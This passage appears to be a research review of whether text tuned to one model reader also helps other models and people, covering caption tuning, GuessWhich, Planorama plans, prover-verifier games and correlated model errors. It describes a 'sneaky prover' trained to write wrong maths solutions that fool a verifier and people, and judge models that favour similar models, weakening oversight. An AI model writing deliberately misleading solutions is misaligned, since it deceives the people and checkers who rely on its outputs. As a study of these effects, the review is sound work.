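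Some reported transfer figures need careful reading because they are ratios of scores instead of gains, so they include what the second model could do unaided. *SkillAdam* (2026) moves skills from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini and reports the share of GPT-5.5's performance that is retained. In the results from Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with its skill file answered 91.2% of questions about document images correctly, and GPT-5.4-mini with no file answered 71.4%. A file that did nothing for GPT-5.4-mini would therefore still show 78% retention.

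A text can help another model more than the one that developed it. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills developed by the small model Qwen-3.5-4B lowered its own score on OfficeQA, a set of questions about the archive of U.S. Treasury Bulletins, from 30.2% to 28.5%. The same skills raised the score of the larger Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model probably recorded sensible procedures that it couldn't reliably carry out. If so, a developer who judged the skills only by the small model's score would have discarded useful skills.

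A change of task can hurt performance more than a change of model. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a skill for handling PDF files in two professional roles. Refining the skill for each role raised scores by 11.7 points in one and 6.2 in the other, while swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A transfer test that changes only the model can't detect this overfitting to a role. The paper also got better results from several models' experience than from any single model's.

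## Text that works for a model and not for people

When researchers gave the same text to models and to people, a model's success was sometimes a poor guide to how well people did. Captions that helped one model find the right image were almost useless to human readers. An agent's success with step-by-step plans only weakly predicted which plan was better for people. In a guessing game called GuessWhich, people did no better with an answering model that had practised with a model partner than with one that hadn't. This last result is weaker evidence, because the model partner had hardly benefited from the practised answers either.

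### Captions that only a model could use

In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used sets of ten frames from a single video scene. The reader received a caption for one frame and had to pick out that frame from the ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Neighbouring frames were often nearly identical, so a useful caption had to mention some small difference.

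Each target frame had two captions. A person wrote one while looking at all ten frames. ClipCap, a captioning model, generated the other from the target alone, so it had no information about what set the target apart. The human captions averaged 23 tokens and focused on minor details, such as a backpack that was hardly visible. ClipCap's captions averaged 11 tokens and were generic and often wrong. One was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it."

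The model reader was CLIP, which converts captions and images into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. It chose the frame with the highest score. Across all 1,872 sets, it chose the target 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with the human captions.

The researchers then gave 1,044 of these sets to 36 crowd workers, with one person answering for each caption. These are the percentages of correct choices on those sets:

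| Reader | Captions by people | Captions by ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3 | 12.8 |
| CLIP | 16.3 | 50.0 |

The researchers built the sample from all 522 sets that CLIP had got right with ClipCap's captions and 522 that it had got wrong, so its 50.0% score there doesn't measure its ability. On the full collection, CLIP scored 27.9%. With ClipCap's captions, CLIP did about 18 points better than guessing, and people did about 3 points better.

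Those two gains come from different samples, but the difference should have favoured people. CLIP had succeeded on half of the sets people saw, compared with just over a quarter of the full collection. If the same captions had helped both CLIP and people, people would have found this sample easier than average. They still made only about 134 correct choices, compared with about 104 expected from guessing.

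A developer who used CLIP to choose between the two kinds of caption would have chosen ClipCap's, with which people did barely better than guessing. The task is hard, and people scored only 54.3% even with the human captions. Three of the researchers tried it themselves and scored 52%, 56% and 76%.

ClipCap wrote these captions, one per image. Nobody had selected them for CLIP or trained ClipCap on CLIP's success, the way Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues later trained a captioner on a search model's success. So a text can suit a model and not people even when nobody has optimised it for that model.

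However, the writer and the reader shared a component. ClipCap turns CLIP's numerical description of the image into words, and CLIP then turns those words back into numbers. A slight difference between two frames might change ClipCap's wording in a way that CLIP can use, although a person sees no connection between the wording and the image. This is a guess, and Dessì and colleagues don't know how CLIP managed it, but some of their results are consistent with it. ClipCap nearly always wrote different captions for different frames close together in the same scene. CLIP also picked the right frame over its two nearest neighbours 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

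The experiment tested only this one pair of models, which the researchers list as a limitation. A retriever with no connection to CLIP would have been a useful third reader. If it had also failed with ClipCap's captions, the shared component would be the likely explanation, and testing on a held-out model would have revealed the problem without human participants. ClipCap is also a weak captioner by today's standards, and more accurate captions would presumably help people more.

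### Answers trained with a model partner

GuessWhich tested text that training had shaped. It was based on a two-model game in Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both models receive a short caption of a secret image, but only the answerer sees the image. The questioner asks ten questions and updates a numerical prediction of what the image contains after each answer. Its guess is the image that most closely matches this prediction.

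Both models first learned to imitate human conversations about images. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for every exchange that brought the questioner's prediction closer to the secret image. The resulting answers are optimised text, but the questioner reading them was also learning, so any improvement could come from better answers, better questions or better guessing.

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) report in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* that the pair did improve. In the questioner's ranking of about 10,000 images, the secret image rose from roughly 1,000th place to roughly 500th. To test whether people would benefit too, they replaced the questioner with crowd workers. Each person saw the caption and a small pool of similar images, asked nine questions, then clicked on images until they found the right one. For each of the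 two versions of the answerer, 28 people played ten games each, for a total of 560 games.

The score is the average number of guesses needed to find the image, so lower is better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran the model questioners on the same task:

| Questioner | Answerer trained only to imitate people | Answerer after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| Model trained only to imitate people | 5.6 | 5.3 |
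| Model after reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People needed slightly more guesses with the reinforcement-learning version, but the difference was well within each figure's margin of error of about half a guess (p = 0.44). They also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, detail, fluency and three other qualities. The researchers concluded that progress with another model doesn't seem to predict progress with people.

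The other two rows weaken this conclusion. With the new answerer, the older model questioner needed 0.3 fewer guesses, and the newer one needed just as many as before. Retraining the questioner reduced the number of guesses by 0.9 with the old answerer and 0.6 with the new one. Most of the pair's improvement on these pools therefore came from the questioner, which reads the text, and the new answerer's text brought almost no gain that could have carried over to people.

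The experiment was also too small to detect a gain of that size. With the two margins of error combined, people could have needed anywhere from about 0.4 fewer guesses with the new answerer to about 1.1 more, a range that includes the 0.3 guesses the older questioner gained. The 560 games also used only ten secret images, and with either answerer people needed only about 25% fewer guesses than someone clicking at random.

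*Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models* (Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues, 2017) suggests why the answers mattered so little to the model questioner. The study rebuilt the pair that only imitated people and replaced parts of the conversation with random words. The questioner was scored on how highly it ranked the secret image, where 100 is the top of the pool and 50 is what guessing would give. With nothing replaced, it scored 92.6 after ten rounds. Replacing every answer with random words lowered the score only to 91.7, while doing the same to the caption lowered it to 52.5. The questioner was getting nearly all its information about the image from the caption.

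Mironenco and colleagues didn't test models trained by reinforcement learning, which may have relied more on the answers. But a reader that hardly uses a text can't provide a useful reward for it. Replacing the text with random words is an easy way to check whether the reader uses it before training starts.

Some evidence suggests that people can benefit when the questions improve as well. Das and colleagues showed people finished conversations between two models, and these readers found it easier to identify the image when both models had been trained with reinforcement learning. They read the new questions along with the new answers, whereas the GuessWhich players had to think of their own questions.

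*Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) had people answer a model's questions as it tried to identify an image. The researchers' own questioner chose the right image 69% of the time, compared with 45% for one adapted to the task in a more typical way and 23% for one with no adaptation. Yet people judged the unadapted model's questions to be as fluent as the best model's and about as relevant, which suggests that a question can seem sensible to people and still do little to narrow down the image.

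### Choosing plans by an agent's success

Balepur and colleagues compared the plans on Planorama, a website they built where people follow a plan to answer questions.

The researchers collected 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts, keeping only questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly without a plan. They then had four language models share the work of writing two different plans for each question, 600 in total, without revealing any answers.

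Most of the 126 participants began each question by looking at both plans and saying which they expected to help more. Everyone then received one of the two at random and saw it one step at a time. They had three minutes per question and could use a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. An agent built on GPT-4o followed the same plans with similar tools.

For each question, the researchers worked out which plan let people answer more accurately and quickly, with a statistical adjustment for differences in skill. They did the same for the agent. They could then check how often various signals pointed to the plan that was better for people:

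| Signal | Maths (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success with the plan | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o's opinion of which plan would help people | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| People's majority preference | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Six reward models | 51.3 to 60.0 | 50.7 to 53.3 |

Across both subjects, the agent's success pointed to the right plan for 180 of the 300 questions, or 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error with this many questions is about 5.5 points, so the agent's success was somewhat informative about people. People's own preferences were right 54% of the time, which could be chance.

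Balepur and colleagues conclude that none of these signals is good enough to replace real use by people. That seems right, but watching a model use the plans was at least as informative as asking people which plan looked better. The six-point difference between the two could be luck.

A simpler test also showed that people's preferences were a weak guide to which plans helped them. The website assigned plans at random, so some people got the plan they had chosen and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate.

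In one of the maths problems, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with a fixed number of free throws and two-pointers per game, and people had to find how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most preferred a plan to work out season totals and divide at the end, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who used the plan based on a single game. The researchers suggest that people chose the more familiar method.

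The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent on some of the least helpful plans. The most common problem was that the reader carried out a valid step incorrectly. One plan required multiplying the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and one person counted six letters instead of seven.

The agent and people agreed more on trivia than on maths, perhaps partly because of the length of the plans. In trivia, plans with fewer steps tended to help both more, and by almost the same amount. In maths, the researchers found no simple feature of the plans that predicted success for either.

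### How much of the disagreement is noise

The agent agreed with the human results 60% of the time, but some of the disagreements are probably due to errors in the human results. People made 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, or about seven per plan, which is too few to establish reliably which of two plans is better.

Suppose people succeed 70% of the time with one plan and 50% with the other. If seven people try each, the better plan will have more successes only about 78% of the time, counting a tie as half. A signal that always identified the better plan would therefore appear to be right only about 78% of the time. A signal that appears to be right 60% of the time would actually be right about 68% of the time, assuming its errors are unrelated to chance variation in people's results.

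If the true success rates are 65% and 55%, even a perfect signal would score only about 65%. The agent's 60% would then be close to the best possible result. But picking the right plan would also matter less, because the two plans would be nearly equally good.

These are illustrations rather than estimates. The researchers also used people's speed, which adds information the calculation leaves out, and differences in skill between participants add more noise. But the calculation does show that 60% can't be read directly as the agent's accuracy.

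The paper's appendix reports a perfect agreement score of 1.0 for which plan was more helpful, but this score compares five runs of the same statistical model on the same data. It shows that the calculation is stable, not that the human results are reliable, and a new group of participants might still do better with the other plan. A more direct check would be to split the participants into two halves and see how often both halves did better with the same plan. If the halves agreed on only 65% of questions, no one could expect an agent to identify the more helpful plan much more often than that.

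Noise can't explain all the disagreements in the data. The reward models picked the plan that was better for the agent only 35% to 43% of the time. Noise pulls accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so they were systematically favouring plans that made the agent do worse.

No reader's score had influenced how the models wrote these plans, so the experiment tests selection rather than optimisation. It suggests that choosing between two plans by an agent's success would give people the better one somewhat more often than tossing a coin. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that other agents might agree with people more closely.

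### Reasoning that trains models but tires people

A model can also benefit from a text by training on it instead of reading it during a task. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of written reasoning as training material for four small models. The models had to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped.

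The first kind was the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer. GPT-4o mini then turned this reasoning into two more kinds, short summaries and explanations written after the fact. A simple program produced the last kind by extracting the relevant facts from the question, so its reasoning was always correct.

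Training on R1's raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's reasoning was among the worst training material for all of them, even though it was correct.

People's opinions were almost the opposite. The researchers recruited 100 people and showed each person five examples of one kind of reasoning. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, participants gave R1's reasoning 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's reasoning 4.84. They rated the mental demand of R1's reasoning at 4.65 out of 5 and the program's at 2.31.

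Length might explain much of this. R1's reasoning is often very long, while the summaries were limited to 100 words. Longer text gives a model more to learn from but takes people more effort to read. Comparing texts of equal length would show whether R1's reasoning had some other quality that suited models and not people.

The experiment is also less direct evidence about transfer than the others. The models learned from many examples and then answered new questions without them, while people only read and rated a few examples. Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether people could answer more questions after reading R1's reasoning. They show that good training material can be unpleasant to read, but the Planorama results suggest that people might not perform worst with the text they rated lowest.

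## Text tuned to a model that also helps people

Feedback from a model has also produced text that worked better for people. Captions tuned on CLIP helped people pick out images, although CLIP had also succeeded with captions that people could barely use. People checked school maths solutions more accurately when the model that wrote them had been rewarded for convincing a small model than when it had been rewarded only for correct answers. In another experiment, people answered more questions correctly about texts that a model had simplified. In a fourth, people took shorter routes when they followed directions that a simulated listener had ranked highly.

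### Captions tuned on CLIP

Dessì and colleagues call their method of retraining a captioner DiscriTune. Their main captioner was ClipCap and the frozen search model was CLIP, the same pair as in the 2022 test on video frames. CLIP scores how well ClipCap's caption matches the target image and 99 others chosen at random. The reward is:

reward = log(e^match(caption, target) ÷ sum of e^match(caption, image) over all 100 images)

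The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the target. If CLIP spread its probability evenly over the 100 images, the reward would be log(1/100), or about −4.6. The reward rises to −0.7 when the target gets half the probability and to 0 when it gets all of it. Two captions that both lead CLIP to pick the right image can therefore earn different rewards, because CLIP may give the target a higher probability with one than with the other.

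To find out whether people would benefit, the researchers took 500 target images from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of web images, and put each one among nine others. They chose the nine images that CLIP rated most similar to the target, leaving out near-duplicates. Crowd workers saw the ten images with a single caption and clicked on the best match. Each worker did 100 of these with the three kinds of caption mixed together, plus five easy ones that checked whether they were paying attention. These are the percentages of correct choices:

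| Captions | CLIP, 100 random images | People, 10 similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Original web captions | 81.6 | 42.8 |
| ClipCap before tuning | 82.5 | 36.2 |
| ClipCap after tuning | 94.4 | 47.6 |

Tuning the captions raised people's accuracy by 11.4 points, well above the margin of error of about 6 points expected from 500 choices per kind of caption. CLIP gained 11.9 points, but on an easier set of images, so the ratio of the two gains would not reliably show how much of CLIP's gain carried over to people.

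The tuned captions also beat the original ones by 4.8 points, which Dessì and colleagues call a solid improvement. That lead is within the margin of error, although comparing the captions image by image might narrow the margin. The original captions were also a weak baseline. They were alt-text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to pictures, and their writers weren't trying to tell one picture from nine similar ones. One mentioned an outdoor amphitheatre that wasn't visible in the picture. The makers of the collection had replaced the names of people and places with general terms. Nobody has compared the tuned captions with captions people wrote for this task.

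Colour words may explain why people benefited, since anyone who can see the pictures can use a colour to choose between them. The adjectives most typical of the tuned captions were "red", "green", "blue", "black" and "pink", while those most typical of the alt-text included "new", "other" and "musical".

A caption can help with this task and still be wrong. The tuned captioner wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, and the person shown this caption chose correctly. The same caption would mislead a blind person who wanted to know what was in the picture.

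### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained the reader as the generator improved, whereas CLIP stayed frozen throughout its captioner's training. Their generator, called the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems. The reader, a much smaller model called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The aim is legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a solution and check whether it is right.

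A prover rewarded only for high scores might learn to write wrong solutions that look right. The researchers therefore had the same model play two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover is rewarded when the verifier gives a high score to a correct solution, and the sneaky prover when it gives one to an incorrect solution.

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the verifier first restarts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and earlier provers. It then stays fixed while the prover trains against it. The verifier's next examples include the sneaky prover's latest successes, so a trick that works in one round should stop working in the next.

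Each solution's reward depends partly on how its score compares with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier scores three of the helpful prover's solutions 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the top solution is 1 point above average. It earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. The other two earn −1 each, even if they are correct, because they didn't score above average. The sneaky prover is instead rewarded for above-average solutions that are incorrect.

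The researchers also tried rewarding any correct helpful solution more than any incorrect one, however convincing the verifier found them, but training went worse. The two provers' styles became easy to tell apart, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of finding the errors.

To test legibility for people, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would succeed half the time. After removing four contractors who had done no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

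For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained provers. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

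People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. They could check them much better than solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. By the end, though, they judged the helpful prover's solutions only about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from maths written by people. The training kept solutions easy to check while the model became much better at maths.

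OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the missing improvement a "legibility tax".

The 45-second time limit may have made the difference in legibility look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The prover trained only for correctness wrote long solutions, which contractors may not have had time to finish reading. With ten minutes and a calculator, they might have found more of the errors, but nobody tested this.

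### When the training text is meant to mislead

The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge over the rounds. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, rambled about what lemonade is and why someone might sell it. A later one, about the cost of painting an apartment, was reasonable except for one arithmetic error. It divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the painters needed four gallons instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75.

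If this result holds up, it strengthens the case that the verifier and people find similar things hard to check, and it means that text trained to mislead a model can also mislead people. But the evidence comes from a pilot with ten contractors that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, although practice would have had the opposite effect.

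In the same pilot, the researchers tested solutions from a prover that had no role and was rewarded only according to the verifier's score. People's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds, even though the verifier generally became harder to exploit. The pilot had only ten contractors, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a high score from a small model is enough to make a text easier for people to check.

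The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went much the same way with verifiers originally trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote long, repetitive passages about defining "useful concepts". With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust.

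Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. But they tuned part of the training procedure for the verifier that was a thousandth of the prover's size, so the verifiers of other sizes may have done badly because the settings were wrong for them.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

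The model may have lost accuracy because it had to solve the problems and explain them legibly at the same time. Kirchner and colleagues proposed separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

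The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator must argue for a wrong one. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making it look convincing.

On a test of 1,024 school maths problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly and the translator's versions were correct for 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The translator's real advantage is probably smaller than this gap, because they used much weaker models than OpenAI had and changed several details of the training. They also note that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy.

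They did not test the solutions on people. In one of their examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The final translator works out that the library lent 42 books and then 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, which the untrained translator had included. The final sneaky translator goes through the same two steps but gives the wrong answer, 126. Anyone can add 42 and 126, but on a harder problem the missing step could be the one a person most needed to see.

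### Texts that a model revised or ranked

In the largest of these studies with people, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini models improved a prompt for simplifying difficult texts. One model rated how readable each simplified text was, and another looked for information that the simplification had lost, added or distorted. A third model then revised the prompt to raise readability and reduce errors, without using any measure of a reader's success at a task. The researchers stopped after 824 iterations.

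They tested the result on 4,563 people with 31 texts about medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. Participants read either the original texts or the simplified ones and answered two multiple-choice questions about each. Nobody read texts in a subject they had studied.

Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for technology and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people could no longer see the text while answering. The original medical texts were especially hard, and the simplified versions explained their terms, such as emphysema, which one described as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs".

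People also felt more confident with simplified texts about biology and literature, although the researchers don't list either subject among those with notable gains in accuracy. Asking people how well they had understood would have overstated the benefit.

Training on judge models' ratings had ruined the captions in the *CapRL* experiments. Here, the combination of two ratings may have prevented similar damage, since deleting difficult material would make a text more readable but also count as lost information. The procedure also had less freedom than training would, because it could change only a prompt. No model had to answer questions using these texts, so the trial can't show whether a model reader's gain would have carried over to people.

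A model reader did have to act on the text in Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, but people had written all of it. Fifty people saw complete maps of simple dungeons and wrote directions to a hidden treasure, producing 1,200 sets of directions for 24 maps. A simulated listener then tried to follow them while seeing only the area around it. A version of the language model DeepSeek R1 turned the directions into instructions for a planning program, which chose the moves. The researchers scored each set of directions as follows:

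score = −α × times the listener had to replan − β × length of its shortest successful route + γ × share of attempts that succeeded

Here α, β and γ are weights. For each map, the researchers chose one set of directions with a high score, one with a medium score and one with a low score.

They measured people's performance as well as their opinions of the directions. Fifty new participants searched for the treasure without directions, and another 150 received one set per map, with the quality (low, medium or high) varying from map to map. Directions shortened routes by 7.7 steps on average. Among people with directions, each increase in quality level shortened the route by about 3.7 steps (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). Directions that the listener ranked higher therefore also helped people more, though the benefit varied between maps.

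The listener did much better here than the agent that tried to predict which Planorama plan would suit people, possibly because the directions differed more in quality than the plans did. Some directions gave little or no guidance about which way to go. People took 33.8 steps on average when there was no such guidance, compared with 25.1 when there was some. Any competent reader would probably rank those directions the same way, but choosing between two reasonable plans is harder.

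Even so, the listener and people didn't always favour the same directions. People gave high ratings to 15 sets of directions, averaging 35 words, that the listener often failed to follow. The listener did well with 19 sets, averaging 17 words, that people rated lower. Zhou and colleagues compared the listener's success with people's ratings rather than the routes people took, so the long directions may have seemed more helpful than they were.

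### Why two studies of similar captions disagreed

People did worst with ClipCap's captions in the 2022 study and best with its tuned captions in 2023, although both studies asked them to choose one image from ten. Here are the percentages of correct choices that people made:

| Captions | Video frames (2022) | Similar web images (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 54.3 | 42.8 |
| ClipCap, not tuned | 12.8 | 36.2 |
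| ClipCap, tuned on CLIP | Not tested | 47.6 |

Tuning can't explain most of this reversal, because people did far better in the second study even with ClipCap's untuned captions. The distractors (the wrong images) are a more likely cause, because many of the video frames lacked the visible differences that the web images had. But the two experiments also differed in their images and participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the distractors.

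The human captions also differed between the two years. They ranked first in 2022, when people had written them for the task, and second in 2023, when they were alt-text.

The two results therefore don't conflict. An experiment that gave people tuned captions for near-identical frames would connect them. Dessì and colleagues tested only CLIP, on a collection that includes consecutive video frames. Tuning the captions raised CLIP's accuracy from 26.8% to 36.2%, but nobody knows whether people would also have improved.

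The choice of distractors during training might matter as well. With 99 random images, a plain description is usually enough to identify the target, so training gives the captioner little push toward obscure cues. When Dessì and colleagues replaced ten of the 99 with images similar to the target, CLIP's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.2% on the collection used for training but fell from 83.6% to 82.0% on web images. The captions also became less like human ones. The researchers suspect that the harder task makes the captioner fit CLIP's quirks. They tested these captions only on CLIP, so the effect on people is unknown.

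DiscriTune may also have succeeded because its training made only very small updates to ClipCap, a captioner that had already learned to imitate human captions. The researchers saw no repetitive or ungrammatical text afterwards. But no captioning study has varied the amount of tuning and measured the effect on people.

The maths experiment shows that starting from human-like text isn't enough. The helpful prover and the prover trained only for correctness started from the same model, with the same small penalty for moving away from it. Only the helpful prover stayed legible, so the reward made the difference. GuessWhich suggests the same, since its answerer had also learned from human conversations before reinforcement learning, which then gave people no detectable benefit.

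Having the model and people do the same task might also help. CLIP and the crowd workers both matched captions to images, the verifier and the contractors both checked solutions, and the simulated listener and the participants both searched for treasure. But people and models also shared a task in the 2022 captioning study, GuessWhich and Planorama, so a shared task doesn't guarantee a gain. It may still be necessary, but no experiment has changed the task while keeping everything else the same.

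How much the reader relies on the text may matter more. CLIP had only the caption to identify the target image, so its success depended on the caption's content. In GuessWhich, the questioner got nearly all of its information from a separate caption, so its success was weak evidence about the quality of the answers. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly on people.

One explanation, that ClipCap shares a component with CLIP, has lost some support. Dessì and colleagues repeated the tuning with BLIP, a captioner that doesn't contain CLIP, and CLIP's accuracy on one collection still rose from 75.1% to 80.8%. Tuning can therefore work without a shared component. A shared component also doesn't always make captions useless to people, who did well with ClipCap's captions in the 2023 study.

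### Counting the results

Seven of these studies measured people's performance with a text and either used a model to shape or rank it or compared people with a model reader:

| Study | Model's influence on the text | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| DiscriTune | Training on CLIP's success | Better than before tuning |
| Prover-verifier games | Training on a verifier's scores and correct answers | Better than with training for correctness alone |
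| Simplified texts | Prompt revised using model ratings | Better than with the originals |
| Dungeon directions | Ranking by a simulated listener | Better with higher-ranked directions |
| GuessWhich | Training with a model partner | No detectable difference |
| Planorama | Ranking by an agent's success | Agent picked the better plan 60% of the time |
| Video-frame captions | None | Little better than guessing |

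Four of the seven results are favourable, but this isn't the rate at which tuning text on a model helps people, because only DiscriTune, the prover-verifier games and GuessWhich trained a generator on a model reader's responses and then tested its text on people. Two of those three results were favourable, and the prover-verifier result would count as no change if compared with the starting model.

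The total also depends on what counts as a separate study. Adding Das and colleagues' test with finished conversations would make it five favourable results out of eight. Each research team also chose a task, a baseline and a reader for its own purposes, so the studies are not a random sample of tasks. Two are on captions, and none are on summaries of long reports.

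## Why success with a second model says little about people

Because tests on people are expensive, a developer will often try an optimised text on a second model instead. If the second model also does better with the text, it is tempting to conclude that people will too. That conclusion needs an argument like this one:

1. If the gain came from a quirk of reader A, it would vanish with reader B.
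2. A's and B's quirks are independent.
3. So a gain that survives with B comes from information in the text.
4. Information that helps models also helps people.

The opening premise is true almost by definition if only A has the quirk. If B shares it, the gain also appears with B, so the premise depends on the assumption that quirks are independent. That assumption is doubtful, and so are the next two steps of the argument.

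### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Developers also train some models to imitate the outputs of others (distillation), which can pass on quirks as well as skills. Nearly all current models also use some version of the transformer architecture, so their quirks are probably related.

Shared mistakes are easier to count than shared quirks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

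Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with quirks, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose them too. But related models also agreed more. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8.

In the Stanford data, coming from the same company made two models only 2 points more likely to give the same wrong answer, and their accuracy mattered far more. Two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

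Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each model gets 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. The researchers applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

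The researchers also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

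Current models seem no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and checked their choices against reference answers. Three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made errors with an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different developers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

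Studies disagree about whether it helps to choose a second model from a different family. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families, which suggests a small benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in numerical estimates, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors resembled those of a Gemma model more than those of a smaller Qwen model. A difference in family is therefore poor evidence that two models have different quirks.

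All these studies measured mistakes on questions, and two models could share false beliefs without responding to a page of notes in the same way. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, come closer to the kind of quirk that matters here. They had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They then compared each model's top fifth with the sentences people had highlighted for their own purposes on a highlighting platform. (The researchers work for Glasp, a highlighting company.)

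In a typical document of 70 sentences, two people who each picked 14 had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9. Much of this overlap arises because people and models both tend to pick sentences of certain lengths in certain positions. Beyond the overlap expected from length and position, the two people shared 0.6 sentences and the two models 2.8. Those models were an unusually close pair, but even the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two people did.

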